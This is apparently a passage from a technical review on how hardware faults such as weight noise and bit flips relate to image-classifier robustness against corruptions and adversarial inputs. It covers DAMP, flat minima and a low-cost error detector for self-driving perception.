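One possible reason for the conflict is limited capacity. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that small weight disturbances during adversarial training improved robustness to altered inputs, while large ones reduced it. The paper suggests that a network facing large disturbances must use capacity to resist them. Hardware faults also occur in more places than changes to the input do. For this reason, *Special Session* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2022), a survey of fault-tolerant designs, expects defences against input noise to protect only partly against faults.

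### Weight noise as training for damaged images

Transfer looks more promising in the other direction, from noisy weights to damaged images. Trinh, Heinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Improving robustness to corruptions with multiplicative weight perturbations*, start from the fact that a neuron's sum can change in the same way whether the input or the weights change. If each input $x_i$ changes by $e_i$, then

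$$\sum_i w_i (x_i + e_i) = \sum_i (w_i \xi_i)\, x_i, \qquad \xi_i = 1 + \frac{e_i}{x_i}$$

In the toy classifier, dense fog reduced the first activation from 2.0 to 0.8. Multiplying the two weights applied to this activation by 0.4 has the same effect. The weights become 0.2 and 0.08, and the scores are again 0.70 and 0.76.

The equivalence fails when $x_i$ is zero, because no change to a weight can reproduce the effect of a black pixel turning grey. The multipliers also differ from image to image, whereas a damaged weight stays the same for every image.

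DAMP, a method from Trinh and colleagues, multiplies every weight by a random number with an average of 1 during training. It splits each batch of images into parts and draws new numbers for each part, so training takes about as long as usual. Trinh and colleagues prove that the loss on corrupted images is at most the loss with suitably multiplied weights plus a term that grows with the size of the weights. This bound doesn't guarantee success in fog, because the random multipliers may not resemble the ones that fog would require. The researchers assume that robustness to simulated changes carries over to real ones.

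DAMP reportedly improved accuracy on a wide range of corruptions without reducing clean accuracy, on image sets from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet. This is the best evidence here that one training method could help with both hardware faults and shifted inputs without such a loss. DAMP's noise is proportional to the weight, like rounding errors and small analog errors, so DAMP should help with those too. It is much less likely to help with a flipped exponent bit that multiplies a weight by $2^{128}$.

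### Flat minima and altered inputs

A flat minimum limits the damage from small weight errors, so it could also link the two kinds of tolerance. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, tested this on CIFAR-10 networks with many variants of adversarial training. They measured how much random weight noise $\nu$ raises the loss on adversarial images:

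$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(x+\delta;\, w+\nu)\Big] - \max_{\delta} L(x+\delta;\, w)$$

Here $\delta$ is the most harmful change to the image within the attack's limit. This is half of a two-by-two test, using loss instead of accuracy. Subtracting the rise in loss that the same noise causes on clean images would give the interaction.

Networks whose loss rose less under noise in their weights were also more robust to the attack, with a correlation of 0.85, compared with only 0.54 for worst-case weight changes. Weight clipping, which Stutz and colleagues also used against bit errors in low-voltage memory, reduced the rise in loss from 1.21 to 0.41 and the error rate on adversarial images from 62.8% to 56.5%. Stopping standard adversarial training earlier worked better than clipping against adversarial images, with an error rate of 54.6%.

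These results don't contradict the finding that adversarial training reduces fault tolerance, because almost all the comparisons are between adversarially trained networks. The paper also warns against expecting a network with a flatter loss on clean images to be more robust to adversarial ones. A network that tolerates weight noise on clean images may therefore lose that tolerance when the images change.

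### Bit flips and damaged images in the same networks

A limited search found no published experiment that injected hardware faults while the images contained rain, fog or noise. In *A Low-cost Strategic Monitoring Approach for Scalable and Interpretable Error Detection*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2023) tested both disturbances on the same three object detectors and two image classifiers, but as separate kinds of fault. They flipped single bits in 32-bit weights and activations, and altered images with noise, blur or reduced contrast (a stand-in for fog or poor light).

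Random bit flips typically caused silent errors in about 1% to 3% of cases. Sensitivity to damaged images varied much more between networks. The two classifiers were very sensitive to low contrast but fairly robust to noise and blur, and the object detectors showed the opposite pattern. A network's tolerance of bit flips is therefore unlikely to predict which weather conditions it can handle.

The two disturbances also changed the networks' activations differently. A harmful bit flip usually made a few activations enormous, while image damage shifted many slightly. Geissler and colleagues trained a decision tree to recognise these patterns. It caught at least 98% of silent errors, and at least 96% of its alarms were correct. It could usually also tell whether the memory or the image was at fault. A reduced version needed only two to four measurements per image and added as little as 0.3%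 to the running time.

Such a detector could help a car choose the right response, since reloading the weights repairs a bit flip but does not help with fog. A smaller share of its alarms would be correct on the road, because faults are rarer there than in the test data, about two thirds of which contained them. It is unclear what the detector would report if both disturbances occurred at once. The large values from an exponent flip might hide the small shift from fog, and the car would then reload its weights and continue without slowing down.

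Range restriction probably gives little protection against fog because, according to the paper, detectors based on the maximum activation miss subtler errors, such as those from damaged images. It may also zero correct activations on unusual images. Running a protected and an unprotected network on ImageNet-C, with and without bit flips, would measure both this side effect and any extra damage when bit flips and corrupted images occur together.
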